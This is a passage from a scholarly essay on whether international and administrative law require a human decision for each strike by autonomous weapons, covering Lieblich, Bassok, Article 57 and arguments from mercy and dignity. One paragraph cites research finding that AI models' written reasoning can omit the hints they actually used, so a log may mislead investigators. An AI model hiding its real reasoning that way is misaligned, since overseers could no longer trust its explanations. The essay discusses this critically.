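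5. Bound discretion is arbitrary, even when it happens to produce a good result.
6. So human beings must make the final targeting decision when lives are at stake.

### Why officials may not tie their own hands

If a statute gives an official the power to decide, the official must decide each case and may not settle them all beforehand. English lawyers call this the rule against fettering discretion. Lieblich cites *British Oxygen v. Minister of Technology*, a House of Lords case about investment grants, as authority for it. The ministry could give firms grants for new equipment, but its policy was to refuse them for items that cost less than £25 each. British Oxygen had spent more than £4 million on gas cylinders that cost about £20 each, and the ministry refused it a grant for them.

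The company lost. The judges held that an authority handling many applications may adopt a policy precise enough to amount to a rule, as long as it will listen to "anyone with something new to say". It must therefore be open to exceptions.

A target profile is a little like the £25 limit, except that British Oxygen could write to the ministry and explain why gas cylinders were different, while a tank crew waving a white sheet at the drone has nobody to persuade. But the case supports a weaker conclusion than Lieblich and Benvenisti's. If a supervisor watched the drone's video and could call off a strike, the crew would have somebody to appeal to, even though no human had decided afresh to attack each tank.

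Lieblich gives two reasons for the rule. Considering a person's case shows respect for that person. It also leads to better decisions in the long run, because nobody can foresee everything that will happen in a complex situation, especially in war. The fifth premise, that bound discretion is arbitrary whatever the result, depends on these reasons, but the second is itself about results, though over many cases instead of one. If the drone made fewer mistakes than human crews over thousands of strikes, this reason would favour the drone. Only respect for the individual could then make the strikes arbitrary, which is very close to the second camp's position, so the argument is less of a middle way than Lieblich suggests.

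### Does administrative law protect an enemy abroad?

The first premise breaks with an old tradition. The Lieber Code, which the Union army issued in 1863 during the American Civil War, treated citizens of a hostile country as part of the enemy and expected them to share the hardships of war. On that view, a state owes the other side's civilians no administrative fairness. Lieblich replies that most wars are now fought between advanced armies and armed groups in failing states, where no accountable government protects civilians. Because the attacker has power over their fate, it owes them some of the protection their own government would normally provide.

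This description of war fitted 2016 better than it fits the present. Lieblich expected states to use autonomous weapons mostly against much weaker opponents, but Russia has reportedly used the autonomous V2U against Ukraine, which also has a large army. When states use these weapons against equals, the analogy between an army and a government department is harder to defend.

Lieblich also argues from equal moral worth that a state may not treat foreign civilians in a way that it would never treat its own. Lieblich cites a 1995 European directive as evidence that states protect their own people from automated decisions. The directive gave people a right not to be subject to certain decisions based solely on automated data processing, but it is weak evidence because it allowed exceptions and did not cover defence or state security.

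The case law on human rights abroad supports the premise more strongly. Lieblich cites *Al-Skeini v. United Kingdom* (2011), in which the European Court of Human Rights held Britain answerable for killings in Basra, where British troops had taken on some government functions. In 2021 the same court declined to extend this to the five days of active fighting between Russia and Georgia, citing the chaos of battle. But in July 2025 it held Russia answerable for planned military attacks across Ukraine. This trend suggests that people under attack abroad can have rights against the attacker.

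People facing an attack do not necessarily have all the rights of someone applying for a grant. Lieblich concedes that humanitarian law does not refer directly to administrative law, and uses administrative law to interpret two vague standards that already bind states: the duty to take "constant care" to spare civilians and the ban on arbitrary killing. This interpretation is reasonable, but courts have not adopted it.

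Lieblich accepts that if the law lets armies attack enemy soldiers purely because of their status, attacking them requires little discretion. The reply is that the usual moral justification for attacking soldiers is that they are presumably a threat. That presumption fails when a soldier is wounded or surrenders, and someone has to notice. So some discretion is needed even on a battlefield without civilians.

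This is persuasive for the sentry gun, which shoots at people, but less so for the drone. In *A Reply to the Critics* (2013), Michael Schmitt, then at the US Naval War College, argues that even a weapon that cannot tell a soldier from a civilian may be lawful in the right place, such as against a tank formation in a remote desert or warships far from shipping routes. Lieblich answers that such places are too rare to matter much. But Schmitt is arguing against a ban on the weapons themselves, so a few lawful uses are enough for his argument. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* similarly argues that the principle of distinction regulates how commanders use weapons, and that the useful question is when they must take greater care.

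### Missiles, mines and the decision at launch

The discretion of the person who fires a bullet, rocket or shell is enough, because circumstances hardly ever change between the shot and the impact, and the projectile only follows simple physical rules. Lieblich therefore calls it absurd to argue that, because nobody can call back a bullet, every soldier who fires one also acts on bound discretion.

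A cruise missile is a harder case because it can fly for twice as long as the drone's whole patrol. A subsonic one travels at roughly 900 kilometres an hour, so it takes an hour to reach a target 900 kilometres away. The distinction Moyes draws for sensor weapons is more useful here than time alone, by which the missile would be worse than the drone. The missile's planners judged a particular building, while the drone's commander judged only a kind of object. Some cruise missiles can also receive a new target in flight, so their operators keep some discretion after launch. How tightly discretion is bound evidently depends on how specific the decision was, how long it has to last and whether anyone can revoke it.

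Lieblich accepts that landmines also bind discretion, and suggests that this may be part of what makes them wrong. On this view, autonomous weapons could do more damage than mines because they are more sophisticated. A commander knows that a mine has no judgement and will restrict its use, but may treat a sophisticated weapon's apparent judgement as a substitute for thinking. This prediction about how commanders behave is plausible but needs evidence.

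Defenders of autonomous weapons say that people exercise discretion before the attack. Schmitt and Thurnher (2013) point out in *Out of the Loop* that somebody has to program even a fully autonomous weapon to work within certain limits, and somebody has to decide to use it in a particular place. Lieblich replies that the programmer's discretion comes at the wrong time, since the duty applies during the attack. The commander who launches the weapon faces a dilemma. If he cannot predict what it will do, he has not really decided what happens, but if he can foresee exactly how it will operate, it is too simple to satisfy humanitarian law.

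The dilemma leaves out the possibility that a commander can predict what *kind* of thing the weapon will strike without knowing which one, or when. The drone's commander might have excellent evidence that it attacks only tanks. In an empty desert, such a simple weapon could meet most of the legal requirements. Lieblich's objection is much stronger in farmland with refugees on the road, where what matters is how the weapon responds to situations the commander has not imagined.

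Another suggestion is to program the weapon to hold fire when a situation becomes too complex. Lieblich objects that recognising complexity already takes discretion. That is true of subtle cases, but a crude rule could handle some others. For example, the drone could hold fire whenever its sensors detected a human shape outside a tank, without needing to understand why the person was there. This rule would sometimes spare a tank that the drone could lawfully have destroyed, and it would still fail if a family were hiding where the sensors could not detect them.

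Finally, Lieblich says that a weapon may not be autonomous if people can significantly adjust it until the last minute. The US Department of Defense would disagree, since it counts supervised weapons as autonomous, but this is partly a dispute about labels. A supervisor who can stop each of a drone's strikes still has real discretion, whether or not the drone is called autonomous.

### Machines that reason before they act

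The fourth premise depends on the technology. Lieblich says that autonomous weapons act on bound discretion as long as they are incapable of human-like metacognition, the ability to think about one's own thinking. This is a little awkward for an argument meant to avoid speculation about future machines.

Much of the premise was already doubtful for systems that learn. Hua (2020), in *Machine Learning Weapons and International Humanitarian Law*, contrasts automatic systems, which follow if-then rules, with learning systems, which find patterns in data without a human having to define the problem or its solution. AlphaGo Zero, for example, learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without anyone fixing its moves in advance, and soon far surpassed human players. But a learning system can produce unforeseen responses without being able to question whether they make sense.

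The leading AI systems of 2025 and 2026 can do some of that questioning. Many work through a problem in written steps before they act, and they can list considerations on both sides, notice a mistake and change their plan. Suppose the drone finds a tank on a concrete plinth in a village square. A simple recognition program would register a match and fire. A system that reasons about the scene could conclude that the tank is a war memorial and that destroying it would serve no purpose, even though nobody had listed memorials as an exception. This closely resembles what administrative law requires of an official who meets an unusual case.

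So the fourth premise is no longer true of AI systems in general. It remains true of the sentry gun and of any drone that only compares sensor readings with a target profile. Whether a reasoning system meets Lieblich's condition depends on what "human-like" means. If it means the ability to reconsider a decision in light of new facts, some systems meet it to a considerable degree. If it means conscious understanding, good performance could never prove that a machine had it, and the argument is again about the dignity of the person being attacked.

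The written steps may also not be the model's real reasoning. In experiments Anthropic published in 2025, models often relied on a hint to reach an answer but did not mention it in their written reasoning. A log of the drone's deliberations might therefore mislead an investigator. A weapon that reasons freely also makes the commander's position worse in one respect, because the more discretion it has, the less the commander's decision at launch determines what it will do. Hua observes that learning systems can be hard to predict beforehand and to explain afterwards.

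Lieblich and Benvenisti could add that administrative law requires more than a competent decision-maker. It also restricts delegation, so an outsider may not decide grant applications in a minister's place, however capable they are. But a legislature can usually authorise someone else to decide, so Lieblich and Benvenisti would need to explain why it could not authorise a machine.

### Do soldiers have this discretion?

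Lieblich and Benvenisti claim that soldiers have a legal duty to exercise constant discretion and that machines cannot fulfil it. Or Bassok, a law lecturer at Nottingham, disputes this comparison in *The Soldier as an Autonomous Weapon*, a reply in the *Cornell Law Review*. Bassok (2020) argues that Lieblich and Benvenisti misunderstand what an order is, and that soldiers have no such duty because the point of an order is to remove the need for discretion.

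The argument draws on the legal philosopher Joseph Raz. In one of Raz's examples, an officer orders a soldier to take a tradesman's van, and a friend gives the soldier good reasons not to. The soldier doesn't dispute them but says it is not for him to act on them, because he has his orders. Raz concludes that an order is both a reason to do what is ordered and an *exclusionary reason*, a reason not to act on certain other reasons. If soldiers could reconsider the merits of every order, their officers would only be giving advice.

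Bassok finds the same idea in criminal law. In many countries, soldiers who commit a crime under orders have a defence unless the order was *manifestly* unlawful. A soldier who obeys an order can escape punishment even if the order was badly reasoned, rested on poor information and failed every test of administrative law. Soldiers also do not need administrative discretion to recognise a manifestly unlawful order, since its unlawfulness is supposed to be obvious.

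Bassok also considers a case in which military lawyers check every order beforehand and find that it meets the standards of administrative law. On Lieblich and Benvenisti's account, no legal difference would then remain between soldiers and autonomous weapons. Bassok thinks one would remain, and that it lies in emotion rather than reasoning.

In Just Security's *The Legal Takeover of the Manifestly Unlawful Order Doctrine in Israel*, Bassok restates the argument using an Israeli airstrike of May 2023. The strike killed three senior members of Islamic Jihad at home at night and ten civilians, including three children. Eli Bachar, a former chief legal adviser to Israel's security service, argued that the order was manifestly unlawful. A few days earlier, Ran Goren, a retired general and fighter pilot, had rejected the claim that the pilots should have refused to obey. He argued that pilots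 do not know everything that goes into such an order, should not have to examine each one, and may rely on the chain of command and its lawyers except in the most glaring cases. If Goren is right about how air forces work, the pilot who releases the bomb deliberates very little about whether to attack.

*Missing in Action* (Bassok, 2016) describes an Israeli procedure for striking rocket launchers within a minute of their firing, before the crews can hide them. The operator has no time to consider whether the strike is lawful and relies on lawyers' advance approval.

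This is a serious objection to the third premise, but it proves less than Bassok suggests. An order usually excludes some reasons and leaves others open. A company ordered to take a hill may not reconsider whether the hill is worth taking, but it still has to notice if the men on top have put their hands up. No lawful order could exclude their surrender as a reason to hold fire. Philosophers also dispute Raz's account. Estlund discusses Massimo Renzo's view that authority gives people "presumptive" reasons, not exclusionary ones. On that view, a soldier should normally obey but may have to reconsider when something seems badly wrong.

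A defence to a criminal charge also does not determine what the law required of everyone else. Bassok acknowledges that whether to obey an order is a separate question from whether a defence will be available afterwards, but treats them together because a soldier deciding what to do faces both at once. They remain separate for the state, which may have broken humanitarian law even if the pilot has a good defence. Lieblich and Benvenisti are mainly concerned with the state's use of power.

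Bassok's reply holds up only on the point that the law does not expect the person who pulls the trigger to weigh everything. The law lets armies divide the work, so that a commander considers the value of the target and a pilot watches for surprises. Defenders of autonomous weapons can therefore say that the drone's commander has done the commander's part, but they still have to explain who watches for surprises.

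### An order to shoot everyone in a zone

On the eve of the Sinai War in October 1956, an Israeli border police battalion had to enforce an early curfew on Arab villages inside Israel. Its commander, Major Shmuel Melinki, ordered his officers to kill anyone who broke it. Villagers came home from work unaware of the curfew. At Kafr Qasim the police obeyed and, by Bassok's count, killed 43 people, including women and children. There was no massacre in the other seven villages. Several officers had changed the order before the curfew began, and others disobeyed it when they met the villagers. Sergeant Lampert allowed a fourteen-year-old with his sheep and an old man with a wagon to go home.

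Lieblich and Benvenisti see Melinki's order as an attempt to bind discretion in advance, much like a target profile for "anyone outdoors". It was arbitrary from the moment he gave it, because it didn't allow the police to consider who a person was or why he was late. The police who obeyed acted as the sentry gun does. The East German border orders would be arbitrary for the same reason.

Bassok would agree that the police had to refuse, but on the ground that the order was manifestly unlawful, not that they had a general duty to weigh each case. The Israeli court that heard the evidence said that Lampert's mercy did not come from discretion in carrying out the order. One minority judge doubted that conscience explained the difference between the villages at all, and pointed instead to better roads and more obedient inhabitants.

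The two sides disagree when the order is not obviously criminal. Suppose an officer orders a machine gunner to fire on everyone in a stretch of trench that reliable scouts have found to be full of enemy troops. Bassok would say that the gunner may obey without reconsidering the officer's reasons, while Lieblich would want him to keep watching for men who are wounded or trying to surrender. Humanitarian law clearly protects those men, so Lieblich's position is stronger in this example, but watching for a surrender is a much narrower task than weighing all the reasons for and against an attack.

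A machine might be able to perform the narrower task. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard consider whether a future robot should refuse orders that appear manifestly unlawful or otherwise in breach of humanitarian law. A sentry gun that could refuse Melinki's order would be better than the police who obeyed it, but that ability alone would not give it the discretion Lieblich and Benvenisti want.

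### What Article 57 requires

The treaty text closest to a duty of discretion is Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol. It imposes three duties that bear on this dispute:

- During military operations, armed forces must take "constant care" to spare civilians and civilian objects.
- Those who plan or decide upon an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm, and not launch an attack that they should expect to cause excessive harm.
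- Armed forces must call off or pause an attack once it "becomes apparent" that they may not lawfully attack the target or that civilians would suffer excessive harm.

Lieblich reads constant care as a duty to exercise discretion continuously. The word "constant" suggests that the duty continues after launch, but care can be constant without constant deliberation. A hospital can take constant care of a sleeping patient with a monitor, an alarm and a nurse down the corridor, although nobody is making a decision about the patient for most of the night. Hua concludes that it is "far from clear" that the duty requires any minimum level of human control over a learning weapon. The hospital comparison suggests a position between Lieblich's and Hua's, in which somebody must have arranged for problems to be detected and for a person or a machine to respond.

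The second duty refers to human beings, and Saxon (2016), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law*, finds that the law of war assumes human actors throughout. Article 87 of the Protocol, for example, requires commanders to act when they are *aware* that their subordinates are about to commit breaches. But officers usually do the planning and deciding. When Switzerland ratified the Protocol, it declared that these precautions bound only commanders of a battalion or larger unit, though it later withdrew the declaration. The duty's wording therefore gives some support to Bassok's view that the law does not demand the same deliberation from every soldier.

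The third duty comes closest to requiring a decision in the 22nd minute, but it does not specify to whom the mistake must become apparent. The United Kingdom has stated that the duty extends only to people with the authority and practical possibility to cancel the attack. If the drone is out of radio contact, there may be nobody who can cancel the attack or notice the mistake. On this reading, the duty no longer applies once a commander chooses a weapon that nobody can recall.

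The rule on choosing weapons partly closes this gap. If the commander could have sent a drone with a working video link for the same mission, the commander may have failed to take a feasible precaution by sending one without a link. But relying on a link may not always be feasible. Schmitt and Thurnher expect enemies to jam the links to unmanned aircraft and combat to become too fast for human operators. Where that is true, the commander must take the precautions before launch or call off the mission.

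For Saxon, whether a human must decide depends on the type of decision, not its timing. Humans should decide whenever military necessity conflicts with humanity, as when an attacker weighs a valuable target against civilian lives. They need not be involved in gathering information, or in actions that soldiers already perform by instinct, such as fighting at close quarters. On this view, human thought may matter least in the last second before firing, provided no difficult judgement remains.

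### Deciding in advance

Most writers who reject a duty to deliberate before each strike still want people to make certain decisions beforehand. Besides their threshold for doubt, Schmitt and Thurnher propose a limit on civilian harm, and people could adjust both to the circumstances. The drone might fire only if it calculates at least a 95 per cent probability that an object is a tank and estimates no more than one civilian death. Near a town, the commander could require 99 per cent and no expected civilian deaths.

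Limits of this kind depend on facts that sensors can measure, but proportionality also depends on the military value of destroying the target. Suppose the commander allows up to one expected civilian death per tank because the tanks are about to attack a town. In minute 15 the enemy calls off the attack and the tanks turn back. In minute 22 the drone finds one of them and correctly estimates 0.8 civilian deaths. That is below the limit, so it fires. But the limit was based on the threat to the town, and the military gain may now be far too small to justify the harm.

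A limit for each strike can also let a high total go unnoticed. If the drone strikes ten tanks and the expected civilian deaths are 0.8 each time, every strike is within the limit, but the expected total is eight deaths. A commander who had to approve the whole patrol at the start might well have refused.

Marco Sassòli, a professor of international law in Geneva, argued in 2014 that humanitarian law addresses only human beings, and that they can make the decisions it requires ahead of time by building them into the weapon's program. On his view, a decision can be made well before the strike if it still fits the facts when the strike happens. Sassòli recognised the difficulty about military value, and said that people would have to keep the weapon constantly informed about operations and plans. These updates would resolve the example of the retreating tanks, but only while the drone can receive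 messages.

Peter Margulies, an American law professor, calls for continuing human work, which he calls "dynamic diligence". Under this approach, people must review the weapon's performance often, limit how long and how far it operates and how much civilian harm it may cause, and be able to override it. Hua objects to a blanket requirement that humans be able to intervene at any time, because a machine might comply with the law better without them. Hua instead endorses Alan Schuller's test of whether it is reasonably predictable that the weapon will comply with humanitarian law, and adds that programmers should make compliance as likely as they can.

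The US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual* states that the rules on attacks bind persons, not weapons. A weapon therefore does not have to make legal judgements, even if it selects targets. The person who uses it must judge whether the attack will be lawful, and the manual acknowledges that this duty may be more demanding when the weapon is more autonomous. This is a sound answer to the complaint that machines cannot understand proportionality, but it does not settle how much the user must know about a particular target.

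| | Profile written | Weapon launched | Force released |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lieblich and Benvenisti | Human decisions here are not enough | Human decisions here are not enough | A human decides whether to strike this target |
| Saxon | People design the weapon to work with humans on difficult judgements | A human decides if necessity and humanity conflict | A human decides only if such a conflict arises |
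| Schmitt and Thurnher | Programmers build in limits for doubt and civilian harm | People adjust the limits and choose a suitable place | The weapon applies the limits |
| Sassòli | People decide how the weapon must respond | People give it current information about plans | The weapon carries out a human decision that must still fit the facts |
| Margulies | People test the weapon and keep reviewing it | People limit time, distance and civilian harm | A human can override |
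| Hua | Programmers make lawful conduct as likely as they can | Lawful conduct must be reasonably predictable | No human needs to act |
| *Law of War Manual* | The weapon need not make legal judgements | The user judges whether the attack will be lawful | No general requirement that a human approve each target |

If the tank's crew climbs out to surrender just before the strike, only Lieblich and Benvenisti's rule guarantees that a person is considering the target at that moment. Under Margulies's approach, a person could stop the drone but might be watching something else. Under the other approaches, the crew's lives may depend on whether somebody planned for surrender, either by giving the drone a way to recognise it or by keeping the drone away from places where surrender was likely.

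The sentry gun does badly under almost all of them. It has no level of doubt at which it holds fire, receives no new information and cannot recognise a surrender, so the soldiers who switch it on would have to be confident that only lawful targets will cross the line for as long as it stays on. They might be confident of that for thirty minutes on an active front, but they could not be for several months on a footpath.

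## Mercy, dignity and the claim to a human decision

Suppose engineers rebuild the sentry gun until it follows the law better than any guard could. It recognises a surrender, spares the farmer, and holds fire when it cannot tell who is crossing. In wartime it shoots only enemy soldiers who are still fighting. Most objections about mistakes would then disappear, but some opponents of autonomous weapons would still object. Heyns, in *Autonomous weapons in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life*, distinguishes "can they do it?" from "should they do it?" and argues that the answer to the second could be no even if the answer to the first is yes. The second question mainly concerns people the law allows an army to kill, since a weapon this accurate would rarely hit anyone else.

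### The soldier holding up his trousers

During the Spanish Civil War, George Orwell saw a man jump out of the enemy trench and run along the parapet in full view, presumably with a message for an officer. The man was half-dressed and holding up his trousers with both hands. Orwell did not shoot. He admitted that he was a poor shot and unlikely to hit a runner at a hundred yards, but he also held back partly because of the trousers. He had come to Spain to shoot "Fascists", but this man was "visibly a fellow-creature, similar to yourself".

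The American political philosopher Michael Walzer retells the story in *Just and Unjust Wars*, along with four similar ones from war memoirs. In each, a soldier has an easy shot at an enemy who is bathing, smoking or enjoying the sun, and cannot bring himself to take it. Bassok notes that in some of the stories a different soldier then shoots. Killing the enemy would have been lawful in every case, but Walzer thinks the refusals go "to the heart of the war convention", because the soldier who refuses recognises the enemy as a person whose life is worth as much as his own.

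In *Programmed to Obey*, the Israeli law professors Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) build a legal argument on these stories. The law of war forbids some attacks and permits others, but it never obliges anyone to attack a lawful target. Soldiers and commanders may hold back out of pity, for political reasons, or for no reason they could name. A shorter version, *Autonomous weapons and the significance of choosing not to use force*, describes the law as a ceiling on the harm armies may do, and the harm they actually do as a floor somewhere below it. A weapon programmed to strike every lawful target it finds would break no rule, but it would raise the floor to the ceiling and turn the permission to attack into something close to an order.

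In a hypothetical month, 100 enemy soldiers come within range of a unit that may lawfully shoot them all. The unit's soldiers kill 90, let 10 go, and wrongly kill 5 civilians. An autonomous gun in the same place would kill all 100 enemy soldiers and only 1 civilian. The gun would have the better legal record, but total deaths would rise from 95 to 101.

Nobody knows how big the gap between floor and ceiling is. Shany and Shereshevsky give no estimate, and five anecdotes cannot provide one. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) cites a retired US Army Ranger who found a resistance to killing so strong that many soldiers would die before they overcame it. If that is right, the gap could be large, but armies train recruits to overcome this resistance.

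The argument is strongest where the law permits killing people because of the category they belong to. A police officer may shoot only someone who poses a grave threat, so a machine that obeyed this rule would have spared Orwell's man without any need for mercy. In war, an army may kill enemy soldiers because of their status, even if they are asleep, in the bath or running an errand half-dressed. Unless Melzer or Goodman is right about the duty to capture, the law does not require the attacker to consider whether a particular soldier's death is necessary, so any such consideration has to come from the person holding the rifle.

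The argument from mercy is much weaker for the drone. A tank's crew is hidden behind armour, and nobody in Walzer's stories spares a tank. A commander might let retreating tanks go to make peace easier afterwards, but he can make that choice before launch, when he decides whether and where to send the drone.

The philosopher Alex Leveringhaus made a moral version of the argument in 2018. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he says that killer robots lack "the ability to do otherwise: not to shoot the target". A soldier can lower his gun because he pities "the poor sod" in front of him, and Leveringhaus thinks people must keep that freedom at the moment of firing. Shany and Shereshevsky value the choice itself, whatever the motive. In their view, it keeps the outcome open, so the soldier is more than a cog in a machine and his enemy can still hope to live.

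They disregard the motive partly to avoid arguments about whether soldiers' emotions do more good than harm. But this makes the choice less valuable. If a soldier spares a man because his own hand has cramped, the man is lucky, but the soldier has not recognised him as a fellow creature.

### Cruelty and programmed restraint

The freedom that lets soldiers act on pity also lets them act on hatred. Heller (2025), in *The Fetishization of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, argues that compassion in war inevitably comes with biases and negative emotions. Anyone who counts the enemies soldiers spare should also count the civilians they deliberately kill. Heller even thinks that sparing lawful targets is more likely to make war less humane than more humane. Orwell's man shows how that could happen. If his message was an order to shell a village, other people suffered because Orwell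 spared him. Pity is also selective. Orwell felt it for someone "similar to yourself", and a soldier may feel it less readily for an enemy of another race or religion.

Heller's point about cruelty is a good objection to leaving everything to soldiers, but it does not count against a human who can only refuse a shot. Suppose the improved sentry gun proposes a shot only when the law allows one, and a guard must agree before it fires. The guard can then spare somebody out of mercy but cannot add a victim out of cruelty. The army would lose some speed, and the arrangement would be worthless if the guard agreed without looking.

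Engineers could also build restraint into the weapon. A gun that did not fire at anyone without a weapon in his hands would have spared Orwell's man. Commanders already issue rules of engagement stricter than the law, and a machine might follow them more reliably than tired soldiers. Shany and Shereshevsky accept that restrained weapons would weaken their argument. They see few signs that states plan to build them, and they worry that a machine made to imitate human restraint might also imitate fear, revenge and hatred.

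This concession separates two concerns in their argument. Imagine a gun that spares one lawful target in ten at random. It would spare as many enemies as the soldiers in the example did, so the gap between floor and ceiling would remain, but nobody would call the gun merciful. Programmed restraint therefore addresses the concern about how many people die, but not the concern that nobody chose to let the survivors live, which is why Shany and Shereshevsky also rely on dignity.

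They do not treat either worry as decisive. A dramatic reduction in suffering from using autonomous weapons could outweigh the loss of choice. They propose that states should have to show a strong likelihood of such an improvement before they use the weapons, ideally in the legal reviews that the First Additional Protocol already requires for new weapons.

### Orders that soldiers must refuse

A human at the trigger can also refuse a criminal order. Under the Rome Statute, obeying orders is a defence only if the soldier was legally bound to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful.

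Bassok finds that courts and scholars have conflated two tests for whether an order is "manifestly" unlawful: one based on reason, whether its illegality would be obvious to an ordinary person, and one based on feeling, whether it is morally repulsive. The best-known source of the second test is the Israeli court that tried Major Melinki over the Kafr Qasim massacre. It wrote of a black flag flying above the order, and of unlawfulness "piercing the eye and revolting the heart".

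The tests can give different answers. In Bassok's simplest example, a major orders his driver to exceed the speed limit by ten miles an hour to get back to base in time for a routine activity. The driver should refuse under the test of reason, because the order is plainly illegal, but obey under the test of feeling, because it revolts nobody.

A more serious example is the Israeli army's "Early Warning Procedure". Between 2002 and 2005, soldiers could ask a Palestinian to walk up to a neighbour's house and tell a wanted man inside to come out, and the army did this hundreds of times. Military lawyers and the Attorney General had approved the procedure, so a soldier who reasoned about its legality had good reason to obey. A soldier who felt sick at sending a bystander towards possible gunfire might have refused. The Israeli Supreme Court later held that the procedure was illegal, so in this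 case a soldier's feelings could have been a better guide to the law than the lawyers' advice.

Bassok argues that such feelings depend heavily on seeing the victims. Captain Levi commanded a company in Jaljulia, another of the villages under Melinki's curfew, and encouraged his men to disobey. He testified that the order had seemed "OK and logical" in the briefing room but became hard for him when he saw the situation himself, which he attributed to "human emotion".

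But the police at Kafr Qasim could also see the people they killed. Bassok accepts that illegal killings often cause no revulsion, and that lawful ones sometimes do, as Walzer's stories show. Revulsion is therefore an unreliable way to detect unlawful orders, although it may detect some that legal reasoning misses.

Many armed forces have already given up this detector. In 2002 an Israeli air strike killed Salah Shahade, a Hamas commander, and by Bassok's count fifteen civilians, nine of them children. The head of the air force, Dan Halutz, said afterwards that when he drops a bomb he feels "a little bump in the airplane's wing". Replacing such a pilot with a machine would remove very little human feeling, much less than replacing a guard who stands a few metres from the people he is supposed to shoot.

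### Weapons built to refuse

A machine might be able to apply the test of reason. In the 2026 essay *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, Holland Michel points out that refusal is already common in software. A chatbot will decline to explain how to make mustard gas, and a complex weapon might decline to destroy a target with many civilians nearby. Amnesty International objects to autonomous weapons partly because they cannot refuse an illegal order, which implies that weapons that could refuse one would be less of a problem.

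Holland Michel is not so sure, because stopping someone from breaking the law is different from enabling him to follow it. If the weapon blocks every unlawful strike, a commander whose order is blocked has not broken the law, but he has not complied with it either, because he could not have broken it. Holland Michel calls this "some third thing" and thinks the problem gets worse as weapons become better at applying legal rules.

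It would be odd to regret this if the commander were Melinki. The villagers had a right not to be shot, and it would hardly have mattered to them whether they survived because the major respected the law or because his men's guns would not fire. A commander who wants to comply with the law also loses little, since he still chooses a lawful attack and the weapon does not block it. The objection has more force when a commander stops checking targets because he expects the weapon to catch his mistakes. He is then relying on software to take the precautions that humanitarian law requires of him.

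A more practical problem is that someone has to decide what the weapon will refuse. A soldier's conscience protects people partly because his superiors do not control it. Melinki could not remove his officers' ability to disobey him, but a government that planned to fire on villagers could buy guns without a refusal function, or switch that function off. Human Rights Watch warns that an abusive government could use autonomous weapons to suppress dissent, and that their mere existence might deter people from protesting.

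A machine could also refuse an order it should obey. Grimal and Pollard examine disobedience through four scenarios involving nuclear launches, where wrongly obeying or wrongly refusing could be disastrous.

### Justice and death by algorithm

In 2012, the philosopher Peter Asaro made an argument that depends on neither pity nor disobedience. In a passage that Shany and Shereshevsky quote, he writes that "human judgement is constitutive of the system of justice", and that no one can delegate justice to an automated process. "Constitutive" means that human judgement is part of what justice is, and not just a way to reach the right result. Similarly, if a computer could predict every vote perfectly, installing the predicted winner would not be an election, because nobody would have voted.

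Heyns applies Asaro's argument to the right to life, which forbids arbitrary killing. He argues that people have no authority to use lethal force without applying their minds, and that they cannot delegate an authority they do not have. A killing that no human has thought about is therefore arbitrary, even if the victim was a lawful target. Heyns supports this with a thought experiment about computers as judges. Even if lawyers could not tell a computer's rulings from a human judge's, he thinks people would still see justice as something only humans can dispense.

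A defender of autonomous weapons could argue that a computer is the surest protection against arbitrary killing because it treats like cases alike. Heyns replies that war rarely presents the same situation twice, that learning systems can change their behaviour, and that consistency is not a virtue in itself, since genocide is consistent too. The first two points concern how well machines can do the job, so only the third would still apply to the improved sentry gun.

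The comparison with courts is a bigger difficulty. Like the parallel with death sentences, it is weak on the battlefield because killing an enemy soldier is not a verdict on him. Heyns acknowledges that decisions in war are different because they respond to an emergency. Asaro may well be right about justice, but his argument may not tell us much about combat. The principle fits policing better, because an officer has to judge a particular person's conduct.

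Asaro's principle also allows armies to keep using accurate machines. If software can tell soldiers from civilians better than people can, the person who decides can consult it. This would preserve much of the software's accuracy, as long as people did not overrule it when it was right.

Heyns calls killing by an autonomous weapon "death by algorithm", and he also objects to it on grounds of dignity. He argues that the weapon reduces a person to the ones and zeros of its code. The person cannot appeal to the enemy's humanity, because a machine is on the other side. Heyns accepts that such appeals are usually futile in modern war, but he thinks people have never entirely lost hope that one might succeed.

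Heyns's remedy does not quite fit his complaint about the loss of hope. He requires human deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop", but not for every release of force. If a commander deliberates at launch and the weapon fires twenty minutes later, the person in front of it still has nobody to appeal to. Either the loss of hope is not decisive, or Heyns must require a human to deliberate each time force is released.

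Arguments from dignity tend to combine three claims: the killer must understand what a life is worth, somebody must consider the victim as an individual, and somebody must bear the burden of the decision. A person can accept any one of these claims and reject the others.

### Grasping what a life is worth

Human Rights Watch argues that whoever takes a life must understand its value and what its loss means, and that machines cannot do this because they are not alive. *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason* (Schwarz and Renic, 2025) similarly holds that killing has moral meaning only for humans.

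In their essay, Schwarz and Renic respond to an earlier article by Heller, who argued that a gap between the decision to fire and knowledge of the target is nothing new. Heller's example was "reconnaissance by fire", an old practice in which soldiers shoot at a place where the enemy may be hiding, without knowing whom they might hit. Schwarz and Renic reply that such a soldier still understands what a human target is and what it means to kill one.

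That is true, but understanding what a life is worth does not lead people to respect it. A torturer understands pain very well, and relies on that understanding. The killer's understanding is therefore at most necessary for a respectful killing, but not sufficient. The people who launch a drone or switch on a sentry gun also know what death means, so ruling out their weapons requires the further claim that this understanding must be present at the moment of firing. Schwarz and Renic suggest this when they ask whether programming a system in advance is the same as deciding to kill in the moment. It is not, but they do not fully explain why the timing should matter so much if the commander understood at launch that people would die.

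Heller's strongest reply is to ask what difference any of this makes to the dead. Suppose a farmer has to live beside the line for a year, and his chance of being killed by mistake is 4 per cent if human guards watch it and 1 per cent if the improved gun does. He would probably choose the gun, and it would be strange to insist that he accept four times the risk for the sake of his own dignity. Human Rights Watch still maintains that the dignity problem would remain even if the weapons made no errors. Heller considers it ethically problematic to reject weapons that would cause fewer civilian casualties and less unnecessary suffering among combatants.

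The enemy soldier has no such reason to prefer the gun, since its greater accuracy makes it more likely to kill him. He might well prefer a tired guard who shoots badly and could take pity on him. The argument from dignity is therefore more persuasive when applied to combatants than to civilians, at least when the machine is more accurate.

### Considering the victim as an individual

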